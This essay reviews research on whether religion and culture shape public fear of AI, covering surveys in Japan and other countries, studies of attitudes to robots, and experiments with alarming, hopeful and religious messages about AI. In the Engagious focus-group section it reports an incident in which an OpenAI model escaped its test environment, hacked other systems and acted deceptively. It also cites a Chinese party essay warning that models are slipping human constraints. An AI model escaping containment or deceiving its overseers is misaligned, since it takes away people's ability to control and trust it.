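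Geraci warns against reading too much into Mori's remark. Buddha-nature is in everything, and Mori doubted that anyone could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. People in parts of Japan also hold annual rituals for printing blocks, so the factory ceremonies may express respect for tools in general. Catholic priests similarly bless cars and fishing boats, which does not show that Catholics are unusually fond of them.

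Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, gave a less religious explanation in 2004, in what he called a preliminary exploration of Japanese culture and Western stories. He thought people in the West use machines to understand themselves, as when they compare the heart to a pump, so each new machine that does something only humans could do before threatens their sense of being special. He suggested that the Japanese separate the natural from the artificial less strictly and can see building a humanlike machine as a way to discover the laws of nature.

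Geraci's explanation implies that people who see spirit in objects should be more welcoming to robots, while Kaplan's implies that people who think humans are unique should mind robots most. Neither predicts how much people will worry about extinction, since a person could be comfortable with a household robot and still expect a superintelligent one to escape control.

### Concern about AI in 25 countries

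*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025), a Pew report on 25 countries, is the broadest recent comparison. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and added its June survey of Americans. Respondents answered Pew's usual question about whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34 percent were more concerned and 16 percent more excited.

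The last column below leaves out everyone who answered "equally" or didn't answer. Japan's figure is 28 ÷ (28 + 16), or 64 percent.

| | More concerned (%) | Equally (%) | More excited (%) | Concerned, among those who chose a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 83 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 81 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 58 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 63 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 64 |
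| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 42 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 54 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 42 |

The first column gives the hypothesis some support. In all 18 countries with a mainly Christian heritage, a larger share of people were mainly concerned than in Japan or South Korea. But Germany is only one point above Japan and 21 points below the United States, which also has a mainly Christian heritage.

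Israel is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, which attributes fear of AI to Jewish as well as Christian tradition. Israelis were less concerned than the Japanese and more excited than people in any other country surveyed. Concern was also lower in Turkey, which is mostly Muslim, than in Japan, with Turkey at 26 percent. A defender could narrow the claim to Christianity, but Jews and Muslims also believe in a creator who gave humans a special place.

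Japan's position also depends on how one interprets the middle answer, that a person is equally concerned and excited about AI. In many surveys, East Asian respondents choose the midpoint more often than Americans do, a habit researchers call a response style. South Korea and Japan had the two largest shares of people who gave the middle answer. Among those who chose a side, the Japanese were about as concerned as Germans and more concerned than Swedes. This comparison leaves out over half the Japanese sample, and many of those people may really have had mixed feelings. Still, only 16 percent of the Japanese were mainly excited, exactly the median among the countries surveyed, which does not suggest a special affection for AI.

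Some of India's apparent calm probably reflects unfamiliarity with AI. Only 74 percent of Indians gave one of the three answers, and only 14 percent said they had heard a lot about AI.

### Earlier studies of robots

Researchers were already questioning Japan's reputation for liking robots twenty years ago. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. About half came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. On attitudes to interacting with robots, scored from 1 to 5 with higher scores more negative, Americans averaged 1.49, the Japanese 1.75 and Germans 2.10. The difference between Americans and the Japanese could easily have been due to chance.

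Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were worried about what robots would do to society. The study's averages support this only weakly. The Japanese scored 2.63 on that part of the questionnaire, and four of the other six nationalities were more negative. The Japanese did have the most negative average about robots and emotions, but they differed clearly only from the Germans. The samples also differed in their share of Aibo fans, who were more positive about robots. Fans made up 60 percent of the Japanese participants and 38 percent of the Germans. Although the study is poor evidence that the Japanese dislike robots, it is good evidence against the idea that they love robots more than anyone else does.

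MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. Of their 731 participants, 479 were in the American group and 237 in the Japanese one. Both groups preferred people to robots. Japanese men preferred people less strongly than American men did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

They also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words when two categories share a key. Someone who is faster when robots share a key with weapons presumably associates the two. Japanese and American men had the same score for associating robots with pleasant words, −0.40, which means both groups associated those words more easily with people. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans slightly more so (0.23, against 0.15 for the Japanese).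 MacDorman and colleagues point out that these scores don't necessarily reflect people's beliefs, because a person can pick up an association from films without agreeing with it. Professors are also an unrepresentative sample of any country, and 95 percent of the Japanese ones were men.

In earlier interviews, Japanese researchers often named Shinto animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, as a reason Japan accepts robots, though none admitted to believing in it personally. A tradition can influence people who no longer believe in it, but that makes this explanation much harder to test, because almost any attitude in Japan could be attributed to the tradition.

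Later comparisons have produced conflicting results. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, found that Britons felt more negative about humanoid robots than the Japanese did. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* cites a review of 50 studies which found that people in Japan and South Korea see robots less positively than people in Western countries do. Some of the conflict must come from asking about different machines, since "robot" can mean a robot dog, a humanoid or a factory arm.

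### Measuring animism and human uniqueness

A difference in attitudes between Japan and the West would not show that religion caused it, so researchers also need to measure the beliefs thought to be responsible. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, measured such beliefs in 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese. Participants read 13 short descriptions of people mistreating robots, such as someone firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods, and rated how acceptable each was.

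Japanese participants objected more than Americans, by 0.54 standard deviations. If answers in each country followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time.

The two countries had almost identical average scores for animism, so it does not explain the gap in any simple way. The measure combined feelings about objects, such as sensing part of the maker's soul in something handmade, with questions about whether animals, machines and mountains have minds. However, the relationship between animism and concern for robots differed between the countries. The regression coefficients below give the change in the rating, in standard deviations, for a rise of one standard deviation in each belief. The first row comes from a separate analysis.

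| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Animism | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Belief that humans are superior | −0.22 | −0.06 |

In Japan, people with more animistic feelings were more protective of robots, as Geraci would expect, but in the United States they were slightly less protective. A general tendency to see life in things isn't enough to make people kinder to robots, and something else about the two countries must influence how that tendency affects their attitudes. Ikari and colleagues had dropped a group of questions about divinity in nature because it was too closely tied to Shinto. This made the comparison fairer, but it may have removed some of the belief that the hypothesis is about.

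The last row fits Kaplan better. Americans were more likely to think humans superior, by 0.34 standard deviations, and those who did cared less about robots. Ikari and colleagues call this belief the main driver of the difference between the countries, but a rough calculation suggests a smaller role. Multiplying 0.34 by the American coefficient of 0.22 gives about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the 0.54 gap, and the Japanese coefficient would give even less.

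Concern for robots is also weak evidence that people don't fear them. Readers may pity Frankenstein's creature and still be afraid of it.

In their first study of attitudes to chatbots, the psychologists Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine surveyed 675 students at a Canadian university. Students expected to enjoy talking to a friend more than to a chatbot, but the gap was smaller among those of East Asian descent (1.60 standard deviations) than among those of European descent (2.85). The two groups' animism scores did not differ significantly.

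The second study covered 360 adults in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China. American participants expected to enjoy talking to a stranger more than to a chatbot, Chinese participants expected the opposite, and Japanese participants fell in between. But when participants read about someone else bonding with a chatbot or a human, approval was lower for the bond with a chatbot, by a similar amount in Japan and the United States.

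Folk and his colleagues found that a tendency to see technology as humanlike accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment, even after they allowed for how much advanced technology people said they encountered. This explanation is plausible, but they measured everything at the same time, and people who enjoy chatting with a machine may come to see it as more human. Unlike Ikari and colleagues, they also found more animism in Japan than in the United States, so whether the Japanese are more animist remains in dispute. The Chinese scored highest of all, which weakens explanations that depend on Shinto in particular.

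### Wealth, work, government and fiction

Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, adults in richer countries were more likely to have heard a lot about AI (the correlation with average income was 0.81). Income was much less closely related to concern. Americans and Brazilians were almost equally worried, although Americans are much richer on average. The age of the population doesn't predict concern well either. Italy and Japan have two of the oldest populations in the world and similar average incomes, yet Italians were far more likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

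People in an ageing country may not want robots even if the country needs them. The Japanese government has promoted robots as a way to care for the elderly, but *Global AI Ethics* (2019) reports that most families would rather have a human do it. Employment practices may affect attitudes more than ageing does. MacDorman and colleagues note that Japanese companies usually retrained workers whose jobs went to robots, while American companies more often dismissed them. A welder who expects a new post has less reason to fear robots, whatever he believes about *kami*. One could test this by comparing the attitudes of Japanese employees in secure jobs with those of employees on temporary contracts.

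Among the countries whose trust figures Poushter and colleagues highlight, those with more trust in government to regulate AI generally had fewer people who were mainly concerned about it in the Pew results. Eighty-nine percent of Indians and 72 percent of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and few in either country were mainly concerned. In the United States and Greece, where about half were mainly concerned, 44 percent and 22 percent trusted their country. Indonesia fits less well, with 74 percent trusting their country and 32 percent mainly concerned, close to the median. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI generally trusted their country more to regulate it. But the enthusiasm could lead to the trust, since people who see little danger in AI don't need much from a regulator.

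Ikari and colleagues mention an argument that Japan's identity as a "robot nation" is partly a product of deliberate government policy and publicity. People who have often heard that their country loves robots may say so in a questionnaire, so survey evidence for the stereotype may partly result from the stereotype itself.

Popular fiction is another possible explanation for Japan's acceptance of robots. Osamu Tezuka created Astro Boy, a heroic robot who first appeared in comics in the early 1950s. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Tezuka, who credited this acceptance to a habit of not separating man from the world around him: "the insects, the rocks—it's all one". But Astro Boy's story starts much like *Frankenstein*. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him. He becomes a hero because a second scientist takes him in, which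 is roughly the upbringing Anne Foerst thought Frankenstein's creature should have had. Children could learn to like robots from this story without being influenced by Shinto.

Familiarity with robots looks like a weak explanation for differences between countries. In *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, people with more experience of social robots viewed robots more favourably, but the correlation was only 0.12, so experience accounted for just 1 to 2 percent of the variation in views. Ikari and colleagues found no difference between Americans and Japanese people in exposure to robots and stories about them. In both countries, people with more exposure were slightly less bothered by the mistreatment of robots.

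### A warning from the Chinese Communist Party's journal

Fear of AI also appears in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, whose members have to be atheists, which suggests that the fear doesn't depend on a Christian culture. In November 2026 *Qiushi* published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said he knew of no stronger language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

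The essay shows that people can use this language without holding any religious belief, but the language may still have religious roots. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and it reached Chinese officials through decades of writing in English, including the kind that Geraci compares to Revelation. China also has its own end-times traditions, and Buddhist sects that expected a new buddha, Maitreya, inspired several rebellions there. Tracing the essay's ideas would require finding out what its author had read.

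The author's alarm may come from the same evidence everyone else has, such as the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026, rather than from theology. There may also be a political motive, since an argument for global governance is also an argument for giving China a say in it. The warning also came with a course of action. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, so officials there evidently think that people can still affect the outcome.

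An essay in a party journal shows what officials are willing to say, but it may have little to do with how the Chinese public feels. Pew didn't include China in its survey. The Chinese adults in Folk's study were unusually comfortable with chatbots, but they were answering questions about friendly conversation and might still agree with the *Qiushi* essay about more powerful systems.

### What national comparisons can show

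Pew interviewed tens of thousands of people, but its survey includes only two countries that bear on a claim about East Asian religion, Japan and South Korea. Interviewing another thousand people in Tokyo would measure Japanese opinion more precisely but would not add a third country. Two countries can differ in religion, employment law, television and trust in officials all at once, and no statistical adjustment can separate so many causes with so few cases. Churchgoers and other people within one country can also differ in more than religion, but there a researcher has thousands of individuals to compare.

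National comparisons are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. One country with an animist tradition where people are worried about AI, or one with a biblical tradition where they are relaxed about it, is enough to refute the claim that religion determines public attitudes. Israel comes close to refuting it. Such comparisons can't refute the more modest claim that religion has a small effect on attitudes in one direction while other factors have larger effects.

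Researchers can test the modest claim by comparing religious groups within one country. South Korea would be a good place to start because it has many Christians and Buddhists, though more Christians, who live under the same government and watch the same television. If Korean Protestants were much more afraid of AI than Korean Buddhists of the same age and education, the hypothesis would look considerably stronger. If both groups were equally unworried, South Korea's place at the bottom of Pew's list would need an explanation that has little to do with the line between persons and things.

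Migration offers another test. In Folk's Canadian sample, students of East Asian descent who were born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot about a quarter of a standard deviation less than those born elsewhere. Growing up in Canada may have changed their attitudes, but families who moved a generation earlier may also have differed from recent arrivals in income, region or religion. Some of the students born abroad may also have grown up in other Western countries. A stronger study would record when each student arrived and what their family believed before leaving.

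## Experiments with frightening messages about AI

In recent years, several teams have randomly assigned people to read a frightening article about AI, a kind of control that isn't possible when comparing people who grew up in Japan with people who grew up in Canada. Their results seem to conflict because the teams asked about different reactions, such as believing that a catastrophe is possible, wanting a law against it, and distrusting a chatbot.

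### What random assignment can isolate

Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 people and randomly chooses 500 of them to read an article warning that AI could escape human control. The other 500, the control group, read nothing. Everyone then rates their worry about AI from 1 to 10. The readers average 6.4 and the control group 6.0, so the article raised worry by an estimated 0.4 points.

Churchgoers, pensioners and fans of *The Terminator* should be about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the gap as they might in a survey. The gap could still be due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, its standard error is √(2²/500 + 2²/500), or about 0.13, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.65.

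The result also depends on the comparison. Suppose another 500 people read about AI curing diseases and average 5.7. A researcher who compared only the two articles would find a gap of 0.7 but couldn't tell how much of it came from the warning and how much from the good news. Even with a control group, the 0.4 measures the effect of the whole article, including any facts that were new to its readers. To isolate the effect of the framing, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts, framed differently.

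Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came close to doing this. They edited the same explanatory articles into two versions. They wrote that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. 718 Americans read one version or the other, and the two groups gave much the same answers about whether people could lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society.

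Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues couldn't tell whether the packet changed beliefs about losing control of AI.

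The finding on safety testing is weaker than a factor of 37 suggests. Hou and colleagues asked these readers different questions about testing before and after the packet, and the second set may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. They asked only one question about AI's effect on society, so that result doesn't have this problem.

Similarly, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports that in an experiment from before ChatGPT, pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to Americans' support for AI. A sentence that called AI a "Pandora's box" and mentioned the end of humanity left them less supportive than a sentence about social progress did. Its effect was small, though. Of those who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who read neither sentence.

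Readers reacted more to claims about what AI might do than to lifelike wording or pictures, at least on the day they saw them. People who complain that comparisons with Frankenstein frighten the public may therefore be worrying about the wrong part of the message. However, neither experiment tested a full retelling of a myth, and a story can also make a claim easier to remember.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

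In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial and cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims of existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". The British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suspected that people talk about superintelligence partly because it makes vivid stories.

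Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they couldn't fit them to the results.

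Participants in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in journalistic quality.

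They then asked whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely each was within ten years (likelihood), and how much it would matter if it happened (impact). The table gives the difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group.

| | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
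| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks the results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four (69 × 0.05) would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

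If existential warnings distracted people from present harms, the last four rows should contain negative numbers. Only one number is negative, the fall of 0.42 in May, and its adjusted p-value of 0.051 was just above the significance threshold. That result alone might have led a researcher to conclude that distraction was real, but the same question produced a small rise in June. The p-value for that rise, 0.45, implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which is compatible with slight distraction but not with a fall as large as the one in May.

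In every group in June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can't rate extinction much higher.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His evidence about individual readers is good, but *Nature*'s editors and the House of Lords were also worried about what institutions do with limited time. Readers can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about biased software, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time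 for facial recognition. Testing this concern about institutions would require records of committee agendas, news coverage and research grants.

### Whether the warnings move anyone to act

Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that warnings of extinction don't hold the public's attention at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

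They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Participants saw each of the 18 messages about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18). This method makes people choose between messages, whereas in ordinary polls they often call everything important.

The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 9% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 6%. The extinction message would lose nearly every comparison but would still be worth using. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, so they can't say whether any of the messages changed anyone's mind.

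They also didn't measure fear. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but they recorded people's judgements of the messages rather than their actions. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme could therefore lead more people to retrain than to contact Congress.

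Each theme had only three messages, so a single weak one can also lower a theme's average considerably. Trippenbach and colleagues say this happened to mental health, where one message in the voice of a chatbot user did badly. Different messages about extinction might have done better. The detailed results put existential risk fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the worst theme in all demographic groups.

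Trippenbach and colleagues are openly campaigners. They believe that AI could cause extinction and want laws to prevent it. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope the resulting rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, would also reduce the risk of extinction. They had no motive to make extinction look silly, but before presenting the test they had argued that extinction warnings fail, and they describe the test as validating that view. Their strategy also carries a risk, since people who join a campaign about children's chatbots may feel used if they learn that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction.

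Their main explanation for the failure is that people avoid reminders of their own death. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI, and their results don't fit it well. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves death, but it did better than extinction. The children's theme did better still, although people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. These results fit better with another of their explanations, that people engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives.

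People can also take in a warning of extinction when they have time to hear the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Sixty percent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

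These people had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of humanity, so they are a poor guide to the public. There was no control group, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The difference between newcomers and experts is still what one would expect if the content persuaded people, because the experts had already heard the arguments and had little left to learn from them.

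### From present problems to future ones

The research company Engagious tried to combine both approaches in July and August 2026. It ran dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that speakers begin with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, move to a recent incident, then describe future catastrophes, and finish with specific laws.

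In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

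Participants in the second round also began to mention *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The new script had prompted this by openly comparing the danger to Hollywood. The films helped participants understand the incident, but Engagious credits the incident itself with convincing them.

Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and focus groups are usually small. Participants also hear one another, so one frightened or scornful person can sway the rest. Engagious changed several things between the rounds, including an argument that AI makes people stupid, so it can't be sure that the incident made the difference. It also doesn't report trying the reverse order, with catastrophe first. The recommended sequence is therefore a sensible idea to test in an experiment that would randomly assign a few thousand people to hear the same passages in different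 orders.

In the first round, participants backed the six policies Engagious tested, such as a requirement to report worrying incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This weakens the case for frightening people into supporting regulation. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently, and a more frightening script would not remove that doubt.

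### Whose trust changed, and in what

In spring 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025, *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*) had 1,491 Americans read three short news items, on language, medicine and romance. Half read about AI in each field, and the other half read about scientific advances that didn't involve AI. After each item, participants rated how much they trusted "this innovation/advance" based on the information provided. The experiment didn't test frightening messages, though people could easily mistake it for one that did.

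Readers trusted the AI items less in all three fields, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for romance. This was trust in the particular invention or discovery described, not in AI companies, scientists or governments. Nobody rated the items before reading them, and no group went without news, so the gaps don't show that reading about AI reduced anyone's trust.

The items in each pair were quite different from each other. For romance, one group read about people in relationships with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. Trusting a chatbot means relying on a product, which is different from believing a research finding. The language items were GPT-4 and a discovery about how babies learn to speak. The medical items, an AI program that detects cervical cancer and an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, were the most alike, and they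 produced by far the smallest gap. Part of what looks like distrust of AI may therefore be distrust of products.

Fear had only a modest role. Nikolova and Angrisani estimate that it accounted for about a sixth of the gap in language (0.12 of 0.75) and a tenth or less in the other two fields. These estimates are uncertain because participants reported their fear and trust at the same time, so distrust may have caused some of the fear.

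Another experiment, in May 2024, came closer to testing a negative message. Americans read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The article on risks was unfavourable but not very apocalyptic. It suggested, for example, that pupils might no longer learn to write. This article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits raised them by 0.40.

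The researchers also report that the negative article reduced trust in science by 0.22 points. They asked whether science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or replaces old problems with new ones. This question measures optimism about science more than willingness to rely on scientists, since someone could choose the second answer and still rely completely on what scientists say about vaccines.

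Two details call for some caution about this experiment. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. They also report the same pair of effects, −0.67 and 0.24, for both support for developing AI and the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

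Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 2026) measured trust in an AI system directly. In their first experiment, 862 people in Germany read about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress, and the other stressed uncertainty and possible harm. Those who read the progress version trusted the AI more, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment had no neutral version, so it is unclear whether the progress version raised trust or the other version lowered it.

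The framing effect of 0.43 also applies only to articles that described the chatbot plainly. Other articles described it as either precise and objective or warm and empathetic. Combining the coefficients gives a framing effect of −0.05 for the "precise and objective" articles (0.43 − 0.48) and 0.03 for the "warm and empathetic" ones (0.43 − 0.40), so a few words about the chatbot's character cancelled the framing effect. If the three kinds of article were equally common, the average effect was about 0.14.

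In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that again stressed either progress or risk, and then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article no longer had a clear direct effect on their trust. People who had read the progress version were less afraid, and this seems to have raised their trust slightly, by about 0.05 points. People apparently based their trust more on a few minutes of using the chatbot than on the article.

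### Fear, hope and support for laws

The evidence on policy depends on which policy people are asked about. In the mock-news experiment, the negative article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on people's expectations of AI. It also increased support for having scientists understand future problems before more AI is released. Reassuring messages can reduce support for regulation, but the positive article in this experiment didn't. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that good news about AI's effect on the environment did, in an experiment with 2,142 Americans.

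In one experiment, 1,200 Americans read appeals about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful appeals raised their estimate of the risk most. The hopeful appeals raised support for regulation most, apparently because they also made people think regulation would work. But the fearful appeals had the clearest effect on support for pausing AI development for six months.

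These results are reasonably consistent. A frightening message can convince people that a danger exists, as Hoes and Gilardi found, but people may still choose a message about jobs as the one that would make them act. To support a law, people also have to believe that it would help. Supporting a pause requires less, because they only have to think that stopping is safer than going on. Oldenburg and Papyshev worried that apocalyptic warnings would leave audiences feeling helpless. The fearful appeal didn't do that, since it still raised support for regulation compared with no appeal, but it raised support by less than it could have.

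FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises communicators to move away from stories about inevitable harm. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the research behind it, which involved 8,255 Americans in interviews, group discussions and survey experiments between 2022 and 2024.

### How long the effects last

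In all these experiments, people answered soon after reading, usually within minutes. None of the researchers report questioning the same people again a month later, so nobody knows how much of the effect lasted.

If the 0.28-point rise that Hoes and Gilardi found in February halved every week, less than 0.02 points would remain after four weeks. But if the same person read a similar set of headlines every week, and each set added another 0.28 points, her belief would settle at about 0.56 points above its starting level just after each reading (0.28 + 0.14 + 0.07 and so on). A single experiment would therefore overstate the lasting effect on someone who reads such headlines once and understate it for someone who reads them every week.

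Later warnings about AI probably have less effect than the first, because people get used to them. American concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, although the warnings have continued. They may have stopped having an effect, or they may still raise concern while good experiences with chatbots lower it.

Experiments also make people pay more attention than they normally would. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50, tested them on each article and excluded 85 of the 900 responses for poor scores. Someone who sees the same article on their phone may read only the headline.

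### Whether lower trust is a mistake

Nikolova and Angrisani hope that clear communication can build trust in AI and reduce "techno-anxiety", which suggests that they see low trust as a problem. Whether low trust is a problem depends on how trustworthy the system is. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 percent of medical questions correctly and a reader thinks it gets 95 percent right. An article would make her estimate more accurate by lowering it to 85 percent, but less accurate by lowering it to 50 percent. The experiments on trust measured whether people's trust rose or fell, but not whether it became more accurate.

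Some of the shifts are easy to defend. People who trusted a romantic chatbot less than research on brain chemistry were not obviously wrong. Readers of the Doomsday packet also had some reason to lose confidence in safety testing, given the attack during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, though the institute's staff did notice it.

Distrust extends to the people who build AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that people saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted these views less well than views of climate science. The distrust therefore rests largely on a belief about AI's effects, which evidence could confirm or refute.

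An experiment could distinguish a reasonable response from mere alarm by giving people accurate good or bad news about AI. One group would read about a safety test that a model failed, another would read about one that it passed, and a control group would read neither. People who were weighing the evidence would trust the model less after the first report and more after the second, while people who were alarmed by the subject might trust it less after both. In the mock-news experiment, expectations of AI moved in both directions, but twice as far after the bad news. Readers may give bad news more weight, or the article on risks may have had better arguments.

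## Experiments with stewardship and other religious messages

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people to a stewardship, garden or parent message about AI, so the claim that such messages are a constructive alternative to talk of apocalypse has not been tested directly. Experiments in which hopeful appeals raised support for AI regulation don't test it either, because a message can be hopeful without making anyone responsible for anything. The closest evidence comes from experiments that reminded people of God before offering them advice from AI, and from research on religious messages about the climate.

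### Reminders of God and advice from AI

For about a year, thinking about God seemed to make people more willing to take advice from AI. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported eight experiments with 2,462 people, covering advice on food, entertainment, mutual funds and dental procedures. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes how the researchers brought God to mind. In one study, people wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dentist's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. People still preferred human advice afterwards, but less strongly. Cutright described the split as "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations".

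Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and so weakens their preference for human advisers over AI. On this account, people become more open to AI because they think less of human judgment, not because they think better of AI. They also tested whether people accept AI because it is mysterious, as God is, and found no support for that.

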